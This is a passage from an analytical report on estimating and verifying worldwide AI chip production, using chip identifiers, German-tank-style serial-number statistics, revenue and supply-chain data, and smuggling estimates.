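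The team tested this on small processors from Texas Instruments, which they aged artificially with heat and extra voltage. When they didn't know what software had run, their method correctly classified 72.9 per cent of chips with the equivalent of five months' use and 84.1 per cent of those with five years'. Knowing the software raised these figures to 82.8 and 92.0 per cent. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) reports much lower error rates, below one in 10,000 after nine days of ageing, for a method that uses the memory cells that respond most to wear. Both experiments used microcontrollers, the simple processors found in appliances and sensors. Large processors contain the same kind of memory, so the effect should exist in AI chips too, but these results don't show how well anyone could measure it there.

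Even a good measurement of wear would be hard to convert into time. Heat and voltage speed up ageing, as does use. Williams and colleagues calculate that raising one processor from 20 to 85 °C made it age 1.8 times as fast, so two months at 85 °C would look like 3.6 months at 20 °C. Most of the measurable change comes in the first three to four months of use, so a tester might easily tell a new chip from a used one but struggle to tell two years of use from four. Graphite is better for distinguishing long periods of use because its isotopes keep changing for as long as the reactor runs.

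The larger problem is that wear doesn't show how many chips a fab made. A million chips in unopened crates would show no wear. A chip resembles a fuel rod more than a block of graphite, since it can reveal something about its own past but nothing about the others. Inspectors might still use wear to check whether chips that a company had declared as unused spares had been running. Nvidia's chips may offer an easier way to check, because the manual for Nvidia's management software lists a stored running total of the time that the chip's driver (the software that operates the chip) has been active.

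### The chip identifier

The most useful mark on a chip is the chip identifier, a unique number that the manufacturer writes permanently into the chip during production. The industry usually calls it the electronic chip ID, or ECID. Manufacturers use it to trace faults back to a particular wafer and to catch dealers who relabel cheap chips as expensive ones.

The blogger nacicankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that the fab writes a chip's identifying number into one-time fuses on the die during wafer test, before the die is packaged or leaves the fab. A 2013 technical standard gives the number a common place on the chip. IEEE-USA InSight, a magazine for American engineers, reported at the time that the number can include the manufacturing site, the wafer and the die's position on it.

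The exact layout is public for some older Nvidia chips. Ryhel (2022), in start-up code that carries Nvidia's copyright notice, describes the 64-bit identifier of several Tegra processors, which Nvidia made for mobile devices:

| Field | Bits | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | 4 | 16 |
| Vendor | 4 | 16 |
| Fab | 6 | 64 |
| Lot (a batch of wafers processed together) | 26 | about 60 million |
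| Wafer | 6 | 64 |
| Horizontal position on the wafer | 9 | 512 |
| Vertical position on the wafer | 9 | 512 |

This identifier gives the place where a die was made, but it doesn't include a running count of dies produced. For example, the number in "wafer 20" only counts wafers within a lot. To calculate total production from these identifiers, an analyst would need to know how many lots there were and how many good dies each one yielded.

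An inspector can read an identifier without opening the chip by connecting a reader to four or five test contacts on the circuit board and sending an instruction that returns the number. Keysight's *New IEEE Standards for Board and System Tests* compares this number to a serial number. In 2013 suitable readers cost less than $250. Altering an identifier after manufacture is hard, especially on many chips at once, although *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) describes tracking by ECID as susceptible to tampering.

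Public information about identifiers in AI chips is patchy. SC Magazine's *detecting and reducing counterfeit chips* calls the ECID "far from universal", though more common in complex devices such as processors. Nvidia's management software can display several numbers for a data-centre chip, including a serial number that is also printed on the board, a longer identifier with no matching physical label, and a 64-bit device number. Several chips on one board may share the board's serial number, so counting boards can undercount chips. Nvidia guarantees that the values are unique but does not explain how it assigns them.

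Recent Nvidia chips can also prove their identity. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a secret key fused into each chip that supports confidential computing, a feature that protects data while the chip processes it. Nvidia signs a matching certificate, which lets a remote checker confirm that the chip is genuine. This proof would be much harder to fake than a serial number on a screen, but the checker has to trust Nvidia's keys. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tries to avoid relying on those keys by using tiny timing differences between chips as a fingerprint. Fingerprints could stop a company from showing inspectors the same chip twice. They would not help inspectors estimate a total, because they are unrelated to the order or place of manufacture.

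Two proposals for tracking AI chips assume that manufacturers would have to add an identifier. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests a physical identifier for each chip as part of an international registry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes unique IDs and a registry the first phase of a Secure Chips Agreement. Nvidia's chips already have unique numbers, so getting a complete list of them is probably harder. According to nacicankaya, TSMC almost certainly has such a list and should publish a tamper-evident fingerprint of it. It is plausible that TSMC has the list, since a foundry needs these records to trace faults, but TSMC has not confirmed it. The evidence is indirect and rests on the age of the standard and normal industry practice.

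### Estimating a total from a few numbers

Without a list, analysts can still estimate output from a small sample if the manufacturer numbered its products in order. Suppose the numbers start at 1, the sample contains k items, and the highest number among them is m. The estimated total N is then

**N = m + m/k − 1**

The highest number in the sample, m, is probably a little below the highest in existence, and the formula estimates the shortfall. The sample missed m − k numbers below m. The k sampled numbers divide these into k gaps with an average length of (m − k)/k, or m/k − 1. If the gap above m is about as long as the gaps below it, adding one average gap to m gives an estimate of the total, N. Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, reach the same result by showing that the highest number in a random sample averages k(N + 1)/(k + 1) and solving for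 N.

Suppose inspectors read the serial numbers of 19 randomly chosen AI chips and the highest is 950,000. Adding the average gap between serial numbers, 950,000/19 − 1 = 49,999, to the highest gives an estimate of 999,999, or about one million chips. The true total cannot be below 950,000, and the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1.11 million. A sample of only 19 chips in a million gives a typical error of about 5 per cent, similar to that of the graphite test at Trawsfynydd. Doubling the sample roughly halves the error.

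A manufacturer may not start at 1, for instance if a new model continues the numbering of an old one. Clark and colleagues derive a second formula for this case, based on the spread s between the lowest and highest numbers in the sample:

**N = s × (1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1**

If the lowest of the 19 numbers were 50,000, the spread would be 900,000 and the estimate again 999,999. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (2023) instead gives a probability for each possible total. This method would suit an inspector who already had a rough figure for the total from another source, such as the seller's revenue, and wanted to combine it with the 19 numbers.

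### The record against German production

The method's reputation comes from the Second World War. In early 1943 analysts at the American embassy in London began collecting the markings on captured German equipment. They started with tyres and moved on to tanks, trucks, guns, flying bombs and rockets. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, later compared the estimates with German records. Their figures for monthly tank production are the best known:

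| Month | Actual output | Estimate from serial numbers | Other Allied intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The estimate for 1940 was 39 per cent too high, but the later two were within 10 per cent. The conventional estimates were between four and eight times too high. For tyres, serial numbers implied output of 175,500 a month in early 1943, against an actual average of 186,100 for that year, while other methods had suggested 900,000 or more.

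*The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) credits the statistician Goodman with setting out the formula for the public in 1952. The actual work was messier than the formula. Many of the roughly 1,200 tank chassis numbers came from captured logbooks, repair records and parts catalogues. The numbers also had gaps, because German planners gave each new model a fresh block of 100 and often left the previous block unfinished. The analysts noticed that low numbers within the blocks were more common than high ones, and used this to estimate how much of each block the factories had filled. For the Mark I tank, 37 per cent of the numbers fell in the first quarter of a block and only 18 per cent in the last.

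Gearboxes were easier because each type of tank used only one or two unbroken series, so the gearbox from a single new tank could update the estimate. The analysts also used the rubber tyres on the wheels of Panther tanks, which were marked with mould numbers. At one supplier, the highest mould number was 77 and the average gap between observed numbers was about three, which implied about 80 moulds. British manufacturers advised on how many tyres a mould could produce. From two tanks, the analysts estimated that Germany was making 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, compared with the actual number of 276.

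### Whether AI chips meet the assumptions

The formula assumes that the manufacturer numbered its products in sequence. A Tegra-style ECID doesn't meet this assumption because it gives a location on a wafer. Its lot codes might run in order, but a foundry could draw them from one series for all its customers, in which case the highest lot code would reflect the foundry's whole output, including phone processors.

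Lot codes could still give a rough count even if they were in no order, because a random sample drawn from a few lots contains more repeats than one drawn from many. Suppose a lot has 25 wafers with 60 good dies each, or 1,500 chips. A million chips would then come from about 670 lots. A random sample of 200 chips has 19,900 possible pairs, and about 30 of them should share a lot. Working backwards from 30 matching pairs gives a total of about one million chips, with an error of nearly 20 per cent. Nineteen chips would probably contain no matching pair, so this method needs a much larger sample. It also needs a good estimate of how many dies per lot passed their tests.

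Both methods require analysts to understand the number they are reading. The layout of the Tegra identifier is public, but Nvidia has not published the layout for its data-centre chips, and its software may also hide it. Nvidia's *System ECID Information*, part of the documentation for its automotive computers, describes a function that returns a 512-bit "hashed" ECID. Hashing scrambles a number into a fixed-length value that nobody can practically reverse, so neighbouring dies on a wafer would have unrelated values. Analysts could use a hashed identifier to confirm that a chip is on a list, but not to estimate how many chips are on the list.

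The wartime analysts often had no description of the formats either and worked them out from patterns. The tyre maker Fulda, for example, had based its month codes on its own name and the location of its main office. German tank makers replaced their names with three-letter codes after 1940 for security, but many kept using their distinctive nameplates. Krupp's factory at Magdeburg filed its name off the old plate and stamped the code on. Analysts might similarly work out a weak numbering scheme on AI boards by collecting serial numbers from boards with known delivery dates and looking for an order. They would learn little from random or properly hashed numbers, and a manufacturer that wanted to hide its output could switch to these cheaply.

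A random sample would be the hardest requirement to meet. Buyers often receive chips in large shipments, so one data centre may hold long runs of neighbouring numbers. If inspectors could visit only a site that bought early, all 19 of their chips might have numbers below 500,000, and they would estimate about half the true total. The Allies made a similar mistake with assault guns. Their collectors preferred to look for tanks, and the estimates of assault-gun production for 1942 and 1943 were 71 and 62 per cent too low.

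Hidden chips are easier to detect if they share a series of serial numbers with the declared ones. Suppose a company declared 700,000 chips, and a random sample of those implied a series of one million. The company would have to explain 300,000 missing numbers. Sequential numbers resemble graphite in this one respect, because hidden production leaves a trace in the part that inspectors can reach. The trace disappears if the company hides its most recent chips, which have the highest numbers, or gives the secret ones their own series. Germany numbered its experimental V-2 rockets separately, apparently without meaning to mislead anyone, and used them up in tests, so the first Allied estimate was 670 when the true total was 1,900.

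Nearly all the known failures of this kind led to underestimates. Ruggles and Brodie plotted their estimates for seven types of equipment, and every large error was an underestimate. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for an agreement that limits AI chips, because they could leave a hidden stock unnoticed.

The V-1 flying bomb was an exception, because the analysts had counted its parts. They estimated output of 18,000 for June and July 1944, when Germany had probably completed no more than 6,000. The factories were making components at the estimated rate, but a shortage of sheet metal held up final assembly. An estimate based on ECIDs could go wrong in the same way, since a die receives its number before its memory and package. If high-bandwidth memory or packaging capacity ran short, numbered dies would pile up, and the estimate would exceed the number of working AI chips. Board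 serial numbers would largely avoid this problem because they are assigned at a later stage. For a foreign chip that outsiders can obtain only in small numbers, such as the Huawei processors that laboratories have taken apart, analysts would have to use whatever markings they could find.

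## Rebuilding chip output from revenue and supplier data

Analysts can estimate Nvidia's output from its revenue and chip prices, without examining the chips themselves. As a listed company, Nvidia must publish its revenue every quarter, and journalists and industry analysts report roughly what its chips cost. Dividing the revenue from a chip model by its average price gives an estimate of how many Nvidia sold. Epoch AI has made such estimates for several of the largest chip designers and adapted the method for designers that publish less.

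### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data starts with what Nvidia calls its Data Center business, which leaves out gaming chips and chips for cars. Nvidia divides this revenue into networking equipment and "compute", which consists mostly of AI chips and the servers around them:

| Nvidia's fiscal period | Compute revenue |
|---|---|
| February 2022 to January 2023 | $11.3 billion |
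| February 2023 to January 2024 | $38.9 billion |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $102.3 billion |
| February to October 2025 | $111.0 billion |

Epoch AI deducts a few per cent for software and cloud services. It then estimates how the rest divides among chip models, relying mainly on executives' remarks to investors because Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown. The executives said, for example, that Blackwell, the chip generation that began shipping in late 2024, brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025, about a third of the total. In the next quarter it made up nearly 70 per cent of compute revenue.

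The price is the weakest input, because Nvidia no longer publishes list prices and large buyers negotiate discounts. In March 2024 analysts generally put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, while a report that September put it at $20,000 to $23,000. Some of these figures include part of a server and some don't. According to one breakdown, an eight-chip H100 server sells for 38 per cent more than the chips alone. But other companies assemble most of the servers, so Nvidia's extra revenue is much smaller. Epoch AI settled on a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024, which is wide enough to allow for that extra revenue.

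To account for these uncertainties in the final count, a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from its range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the estimate, and the middle 90 per cent of results give the range around it. For July to September 2024, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more memory), with a range of 676,000 to 930,000. This range is reliable only if the inputs are. If all the price reports were too high, for example, the results would tend to be too low, and repeating the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

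In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave outsiders a rare chance to check the price. He said that Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, meaning H100s and H200s, for $100 billion outside China. That works out at $100 billion ÷ 4 million = $25,000 each. But when Epoch AI added up the Hopper share of Nvidia's published revenue, it got about $126 billion. The number of chips depends heavily on which total and which price an analyst uses:

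| Average price | Chips if revenue was $100 billion | Chips if revenue was $126 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5.0 million | 6.3 million |
| $25,000 | 4.0 million | 5.0 million |
| $30,000 | 3.3 million | 4.2 million |

Huang may have rounded $126 billion down to $100 billion, though the difference is large. The larger total may also include servers, or a cheaper data-centre chip called the L40, which Epoch AI does not count separately. Epoch AI preferred a price near $30,000, partly because it implies 4.2 million chips, which would round to Huang's 4 million, while 5 million would not.

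### Designers that publish less

Google long kept its TPUs for its own data centres, so for most of their history it had no TPU sales to count. But Google buys them from Broadcom, a company that turns Google's design into a chip that can be manufactured and orders it from TSMC. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion in AI semiconductor revenue for its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives have said that custom AI chips make up about 65 to 70 per cent of that revenue, or $8 to $8.5 billion. The other main customer was Meta, which reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting this leaves $7 to $7.5 billion from Google.

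Few people outside the two companies know what Google pays per chip, so Epoch AI builds the price up from the parts. It adds the costs of the processor die, the high-bandwidth memory, the packaging, and smaller items such as the circuit board. It then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

**price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)**

The seventh-generation TPU costs about $5,000 to make. With a margin of 60 per cent, Google would pay $12,500 per chip ($5,000 ÷ 0.4). Epoch AI thinks the margin could be from 50 to 65 per cent, which gives prices from $10,000 to about $14,300. A billion dollars would buy 100,000 chips at the low price and about 70,000 at the high one. Outside estimates of the price differ even more, from $8,000 to $13,000.

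Google's share of Broadcom's revenue has since become harder to isolate. Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in the quarter ending in early August 2026, more than in all of fiscal 2024, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* lists growing shipments of TPUs for Google and Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, an Epoch AI update, estimates that roughly 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter. If custom chips made up 60 per cent of Broadcom's AI revenue and TPUs cost $12,000 each, an error of ten percentage points in the TPU share of custom-chip revenue would change that count by more than 80,000.

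A similar problem arises within AMD, which reports revenue from its AI chips together with revenue from its ordinary server processors. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could only place the AI chips' share of AMD's data-centre revenue between 25 and 40 per cent. The top of that range implies 60 per cent more chips than the bottom, even if the price per chip is certain.

The Chinese designer Cambricon publishes far more. According to its annual report, it produced 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436, so its stock grew by about 10,000. These totals cover all its products, including small chips for devices outside data centres. To exclude the small chips, Epoch AI first calculates the 2024 totals. Reported production grew by 409.84 per cent in 2025, so Cambricon made 127,673 ÷ 5.0984 ≈ 25,042 chips in 2024. A similar calculation gives 38,943 chips sold that year. Epoch AI assumes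 that 25,042 of these were the company's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, and that the other 13,901 were small chips. The small chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan each. At the same price, the small-chip revenue of 3.39 million yuan in 2025 corresponds to about 7,200 chips, which leaves 110,232 Siyuan 590s sold that year.

The 2024 step looks unreliable. If the production figure covers every product, as it does for 2025, some of the 13,901 could be chips that Cambricon made earlier and sold from stock. Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, who put Siyuan 590 shipments in 2024 at 25,000 to 26,000. Any mistake here hardly affects the 2025 result, because even if Cambricon had sold no small chips that year, the number of Siyuan 590s would rise by less than 7 per cent. Dividing Cambricon's data-centre revenue by the chip count gives an average price of about 58,760 yuan,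 or $8,500. This reverses the Nvidia calculation, which starts with the price and derives the count.

### How the estimates compare with company figures

Companies have occasionally disclosed the number of chips themselves, which allows a direct comparison:

| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025, outside China | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
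| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025, outside China | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Amazon Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | 2.5 million at first | 1.4 million | +79% |

Epoch AI had seen Huang's figure and sensibly used it to adjust its Hopper estimate, so the 8 per cent difference can't serve as a test of the method. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in January staff found a bug that had made the model use higher prices than they intended. Correcting it would have pushed the Hopper count above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions slightly, and the total barely changed.

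Blackwell is a better test, since Epoch AI left the mismatch in place. Huang actually said 6 million, because he was counting the two processor dies in each package separately. Epoch AI's 2.54 million packages would contain only about 5.1 million dies, and rounding doesn't explain the difference. Epoch AI may have attributed some of Blackwell's revenue to Hopper. The surplus of 300,000 Hoppers represents nearly $9 billion, which would pay for roughly 220,000 Blackwells at the model's prices and close about half the gap. Epoch AI may also have set Blackwell's price too high, for instance by assuming that nearly all buyers chose the more expensive versions. An average price 15 per cent lower would close the gap.

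Huang's way of counting could have caused a much larger error than any of these. An inspector who read "6 million GPUs" as 6 million packages would have estimated Nvidia's Blackwell output at twice its true level. Whoever declares chip output would need to specify whether the count is of dies, packages or boards.

Amazon's Trainium2 was the only one of the three for which the estimate came before the company's own figure. Epoch AI published its data on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and Amazon disclosed its number on 5 February. In a note in the January data, Epoch AI said it was "relatively confident" that Amazon had received more than 2 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million in March.

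The miss was large because Amazon publishes no revenue from making or buying these chips. Epoch AI started instead from two large data centres, in Indiana and Mississippi, that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that these held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to guess what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at these sites (70 to 85 per cent) and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used (60 to 90 per cent). Multiplying the midpoints puts 58 per cent of all Trainium2 chips at the two sites. If Amazon's total is right, the true share was about 74 per cent. The count of chips at the two sites may well have been accurate, and the error may have come entirely from estimating how many were elsewhere.

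A forecast based on the supply chain did better. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used packaging orders at TSMC to predict that the foundry would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding the 300,000 or so that Amazon probably received in 2024 gives 1.4 million, the same number that Amazon said had "landed". One good forecast may be luck, and "landed" could mean delivered or running. Epoch AI allows for an error of perhaps 10 per cent either way in Amazon's figure.

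These results are poor compared with those of the blind graphite test at Trawsfynydd, but the team there could take samples from inside the reactor. Epoch AI works only with what companies choose or are required to publish. Inspectors with a right to see Broadcom's invoices to Google would not need to guess at a profit margin. The 79 per cent error shows how far off outsiders' estimates can be without a revenue figure. When they have one, they can expect an error closer to that for Blackwell.

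Several of Epoch AI's other corrections in 2026 concerned its own calculations rather than the companies' figures. In January it revised its view of which TPU models Broadcom had shipped and when. The revision raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only about 5 per cent, but its estimate of their computing power by 36 per cent, because more of them were recent models. In April Epoch AI reported in its *Changelog* (2026) for a related dataset on chip ownership that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which had added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the world total.

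### Limits set by the supply chain

Every AI chip uses materials and factory time that other companies supply, so the supply of these inputs limits how many chips can be made. The limit is useful only if the input is scarce. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) used only about 10 per cent of TSMC's advanced wafer capacity in 2025. Phones and other products took most of the rest. Wafer supply alone would have allowed several times as many AI chips as anyone thinks exist. The same four companies used around 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and 87 per cent of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, so these two inputs set much tighter limits.

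Memory gives the simpler calculation:

**maximum number of chips = memory sales ÷ (price per gigabyte × gigabytes per chip)**

The memory maker Micron put worldwide 2025 sales of high-bandwidth memory at about $35 billion, and Goldman Sachs independently estimated $36 billion. A gigabyte costs roughly $10 to $20. Nvidia's B300, the newer version of Blackwell, uses 288 gigabytes. At $15 per gigabyte, each B300 needs $4,320 of memory, so the world's entire supply would have been enough for about 8.1 million of them. It would have been enough for 6.1 million at $20 per gigabyte and 12.2 million at $10. At $15 per gigabyte, the same supply would have been enough for about 29 million H100s, which use 80 gigabytes each.

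This check can rule out very large errors. Nobody could have made 20 million B300s in 2025, whatever their accounts showed. But it is far too imprecise to detect a moderate secret stock. Half a million hidden B300s would have needed about $2.2 billion of memory, or 6 per cent of the market, and analysts disagree by nearly that much about who bought the memory they know was sold. The market researcher TrendForce attributes 95 per cent of it to the four American designers, while Epoch AI attributes 90 per cent. The difference is worth $1.75 billion, enough memory for 400,000 B300s.

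Packaging gives a more direct test of the sales estimates. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but industry reports put it at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Epoch AI assumes steady growth between these dates and calculates how many packaging wafers its chip counts, including unsold stock, would have needed. The result is 87 per cent of the 2025 capacity, so the four designers could have made at most about 15 per cent more chips of the same kinds at TSMC. For the first quarter of 2025 the figure is 99 per cent, which leaves almost no room for more production. However, Epoch AI warns that estimates for single quarters depend heavily on its assumptions about timing. Manufacturers package a chip about eight weeks before its sale, so a small change in that delay moves many chips from one quarter to the next.

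These limits catch overestimates better than underestimates. If Epoch AI had greatly overestimated the number of chips, those chips would have needed more packaging than existed. If it had underestimated the number, the calculation would only have shown some spare capacity. Epoch AI calls this unexplained part of the supply "Other". It resembles an inventory difference because it could include hidden production, but also unused machines, purchases by smaller companies, and error.

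The unexplained part can still be informative when it changes suddenly. In the last quarter of 2024, it rose to 36 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and this unexplained memory was worth about $2.65 billion. The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China that December, and companies there reportedly bought as much as they could beforehand. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December alone. If most held 16 gigabytes, at $12 to $15 per gigabyte, they were worth $1.3 to $1.7 billion, or more than half of the unexplained memory. Early in 2025 the unexplained share fell to 15 per cent. The buyers were stockpiling parts, so an analyst who looked only at chip sales would have missed this.

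Server makers could provide another check, as companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers that contain Nvidia's chips. Most Blackwells go into racks of 72. Nvidia said that large customers were installing almost 1,000 racks a week by April 2025, and Jon Peddie Research's *AI processor sales are moving all the needles* reports deliveries at a rising rate of more than 1,000 a week. At 1,000 a week, the 26 weeks from May to October would account for 1,000 × 72 × 26 ≈ 1.9 million chips. Adding the Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped before May brings the total closer to both Epoch AI's 2.54 million and Huang's 3 million, but the rate is too approximate to show which estimate is more accurate, and it also comes from Nvidia. The assemblers' own records would be more valuable because they would not depend on Nvidia's statements.

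Governments on both sides of a border collect customs records, so an exporter's entry should match an importer's. The records usually give a value, a weight and a tariff code that describes the goods. But the codes are broad, and an AI server may share one with many other computers. The same processor can also cross several borders, first as a packaged chip and later inside a server, so adding up every country's exports would count it more than once.

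A final source is the accounts of the buyers. Large cloud companies publish their capital spending, but not how much of it goes on chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data checks whether its estimates fit these budgets. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11 per cent in 2024. Keeping that share for 2025 would have meant that Nvidia received a shrinking part of Meta's budget during a boom in AI spending, so Epoch AI raised it to about 13 per cent. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so Meta would have spent about $26 billion of its $72 billion budget on Nvidia equipment. An 11 per cent share would give $22 billion, which is also plausible, so capital spending can rule out absurd estimates but is of little help in choosing between reasonable ones.

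### Why an invoice is better evidence than a log

A state whose honesty is in doubt keeps its own reactor operating logs and, as Fetter warned, could falsify them without anyone else's help. A chip sale, by contrast, appears in both the seller's and the buyer's books. To hide the sale of 100,000 chips at $25,000 each, Nvidia would have to remove $2.5 billion from its revenue, and the buyer would have to remove the same amount from its spending. The foundry and the memory maker would still have records of what they supplied. Each company also has its own auditors and tax authority, and a false entry that helped one company could expose another to prosecution.

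Suppliers and customers also have a reason to resolve disagreements about how many chips were delivered, since suppliers want to be paid for every chip and customers don't want to pay for chips that never arrived. One company's records can also fill gaps in another's, as in the estimate of Google's TPUs. Broadcom doesn't disclose how much each customer spends, but Meta had to disclose its payments to Broadcom because Broadcom's chief executive sat on Meta's board. Epoch AI could then subtract Meta's payments from Broadcom's total.

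Invoices for AI chips are likely to be more reliable if they were issued before any agreement limited how many chips a company may own. This helps a reconstruction of past output, because companies have already issued millions of such invoices. Nvidia has wanted investors to see high sales, and the law punishes it for exaggerating them. Neither pressure encourages it to hide chips. An agreement could change that, since a company near its limit would benefit from reporting fewer.

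Weapon plutonium never had a commercial record of this kind. Governments made it for their own use, so it had no market price, and no producer reported sales to shareholders. An analyst who discovered a weapons programme's full budget would still have had no price to divide it by. The nearest equivalent is Russia's financial record of transfers between its atomic energy and defence ministries, but both answered to the same government, which could have ordered them to alter their books together. The commercial record for chips depends on companies that no single authority controls, so it is much weaker in a closed supply chain, where every company answers to one state.

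Even where the companies are independent, the published estimates often rely on the same sources. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis for evidence on the H100's price, the timing of Trainium2 production, memory exports to China and Huawei's output. Many other analysts presumably read the same reports. If two independent estimates are each uncertain by 15 per cent, their average is uncertain by about 11 per cent. If both rely on the same price report, averaging them leaves the uncertainty at 15 per cent, and their agreement is very little evidence that they are right. Epoch AI's three datasets are connected in the same way, because the component and ownership datasets both start from its sales counts.

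Some supposedly separate estimates differ widely. Meta announced in January 2024 that it would buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, while the research firm Omdia later estimated that Meta had bought 224,000. Meta never said whether it had carried out its plan, so either number could be right, though its invoices would show how many it bought.

Revenue also excludes chips that a company has made but not sold. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, apparently intended for Chinese customers. That is more than a sixth of all the Hoppers that Huang said Nvidia had sold. Earlier that year, new American export rules had left it with an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s. A company must list unsold chips in its accounts, but it values them at what they cost to make. Epoch AI puts the cost of an H200 at $3,480, so 700,000 would appear in the accounts as about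 $2.4 billion. An analyst who divided this by a selling price of $25,000 would find fewer than 100,000 chips.

A sale does not show that a chip is in use, either. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in September 2026 that his company sometimes wondered whether customers would install its chips on time (Millward 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). This hardly matters for an agreement that limits ownership, since a chip in a warehouse still counts. But inspectors who compared sales records with data centres would find fewer chips running than sold, even if everyone had been honest.

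Chips that companies design for themselves are the most serious problem, and they make up a large part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Google's chips are relatively easy to trace because it buys them from Broadcom. Amazon does more of the work itself, through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, and pays its outside design partners much less. Its payments to suppliers are spread across its accounts, which don't list Trainium2 spending separately. Meta has said only that it has installed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, most of them probably much weaker than an H100, and Microsoft has published little about its Maia chips. Epoch AI believes that all the chips it doesn't track add up to less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power, but it bases this partly on general knowledge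 of the industry. The best third-party records of chips like these are in the accounts of the foundry and the memory makers, since TSMC has to bill Amazon or its partners for every wafer even if Amazon never sells a chip.

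## Where the commercial record breaks off

An invoice shows who bought a chip, but the buyer may then send it somewhere else. This diversion makes the national totals wrong but leaves the world total correct, because the seller still counts the chip in its revenue. A closed supply chain can also make the world total wrong, because a single state can decide what outsiders learn about production. China is the main case of both problems, since American export controls limit what it may buy and have pushed it to make more chips itself.

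### How many chips reached China against the rules

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but about a third of China's. Adding the smuggling range to the roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China had acquired through legal imports and its own production gives a total of 1.5 to 2.8 million. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, which American rules generally allow.

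Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. The first uses indictments and press investigations to track chips diverted from their declared supply chain. The second uses reporting on the resale market inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The diversion route begins with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90 per cent of that computing power. The list is too long in one way, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It is too short in another, because journalists and prosecutors miss cases. The estimate corrects for both:

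**smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected**

Epoch AI assumes that reporting is about 80 per cent accurate and makes further deductions for individual cases. Suppose that after these deductions 150,000 H100-equivalents on the list really reached China. The total then depends on the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
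|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 190,000 |
| 60 per cent | 250,000 |
| 25 per cent | 600,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1.5 million |

This simplified version comes close to the diversion route's actual result, a median of 530,000 with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate therefore accounts for most of the spread. Epoch AI gives it a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, though a footnote gives the range as 10 to 60 per cent. The choice between 60 and 80 affects only the low end of the estimate.

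Nobody can measure the detection rate without already knowing how much smuggling there is. Epoch AI based its figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (about 33 per cent). It reasons that chip smuggling is easier to detect than many illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier deals. That is plausible, but a single discovery can still greatly change the total in the list of cases. Without the Supermicro indictment of March 2026, the list would contain half as many H100-equivalents.

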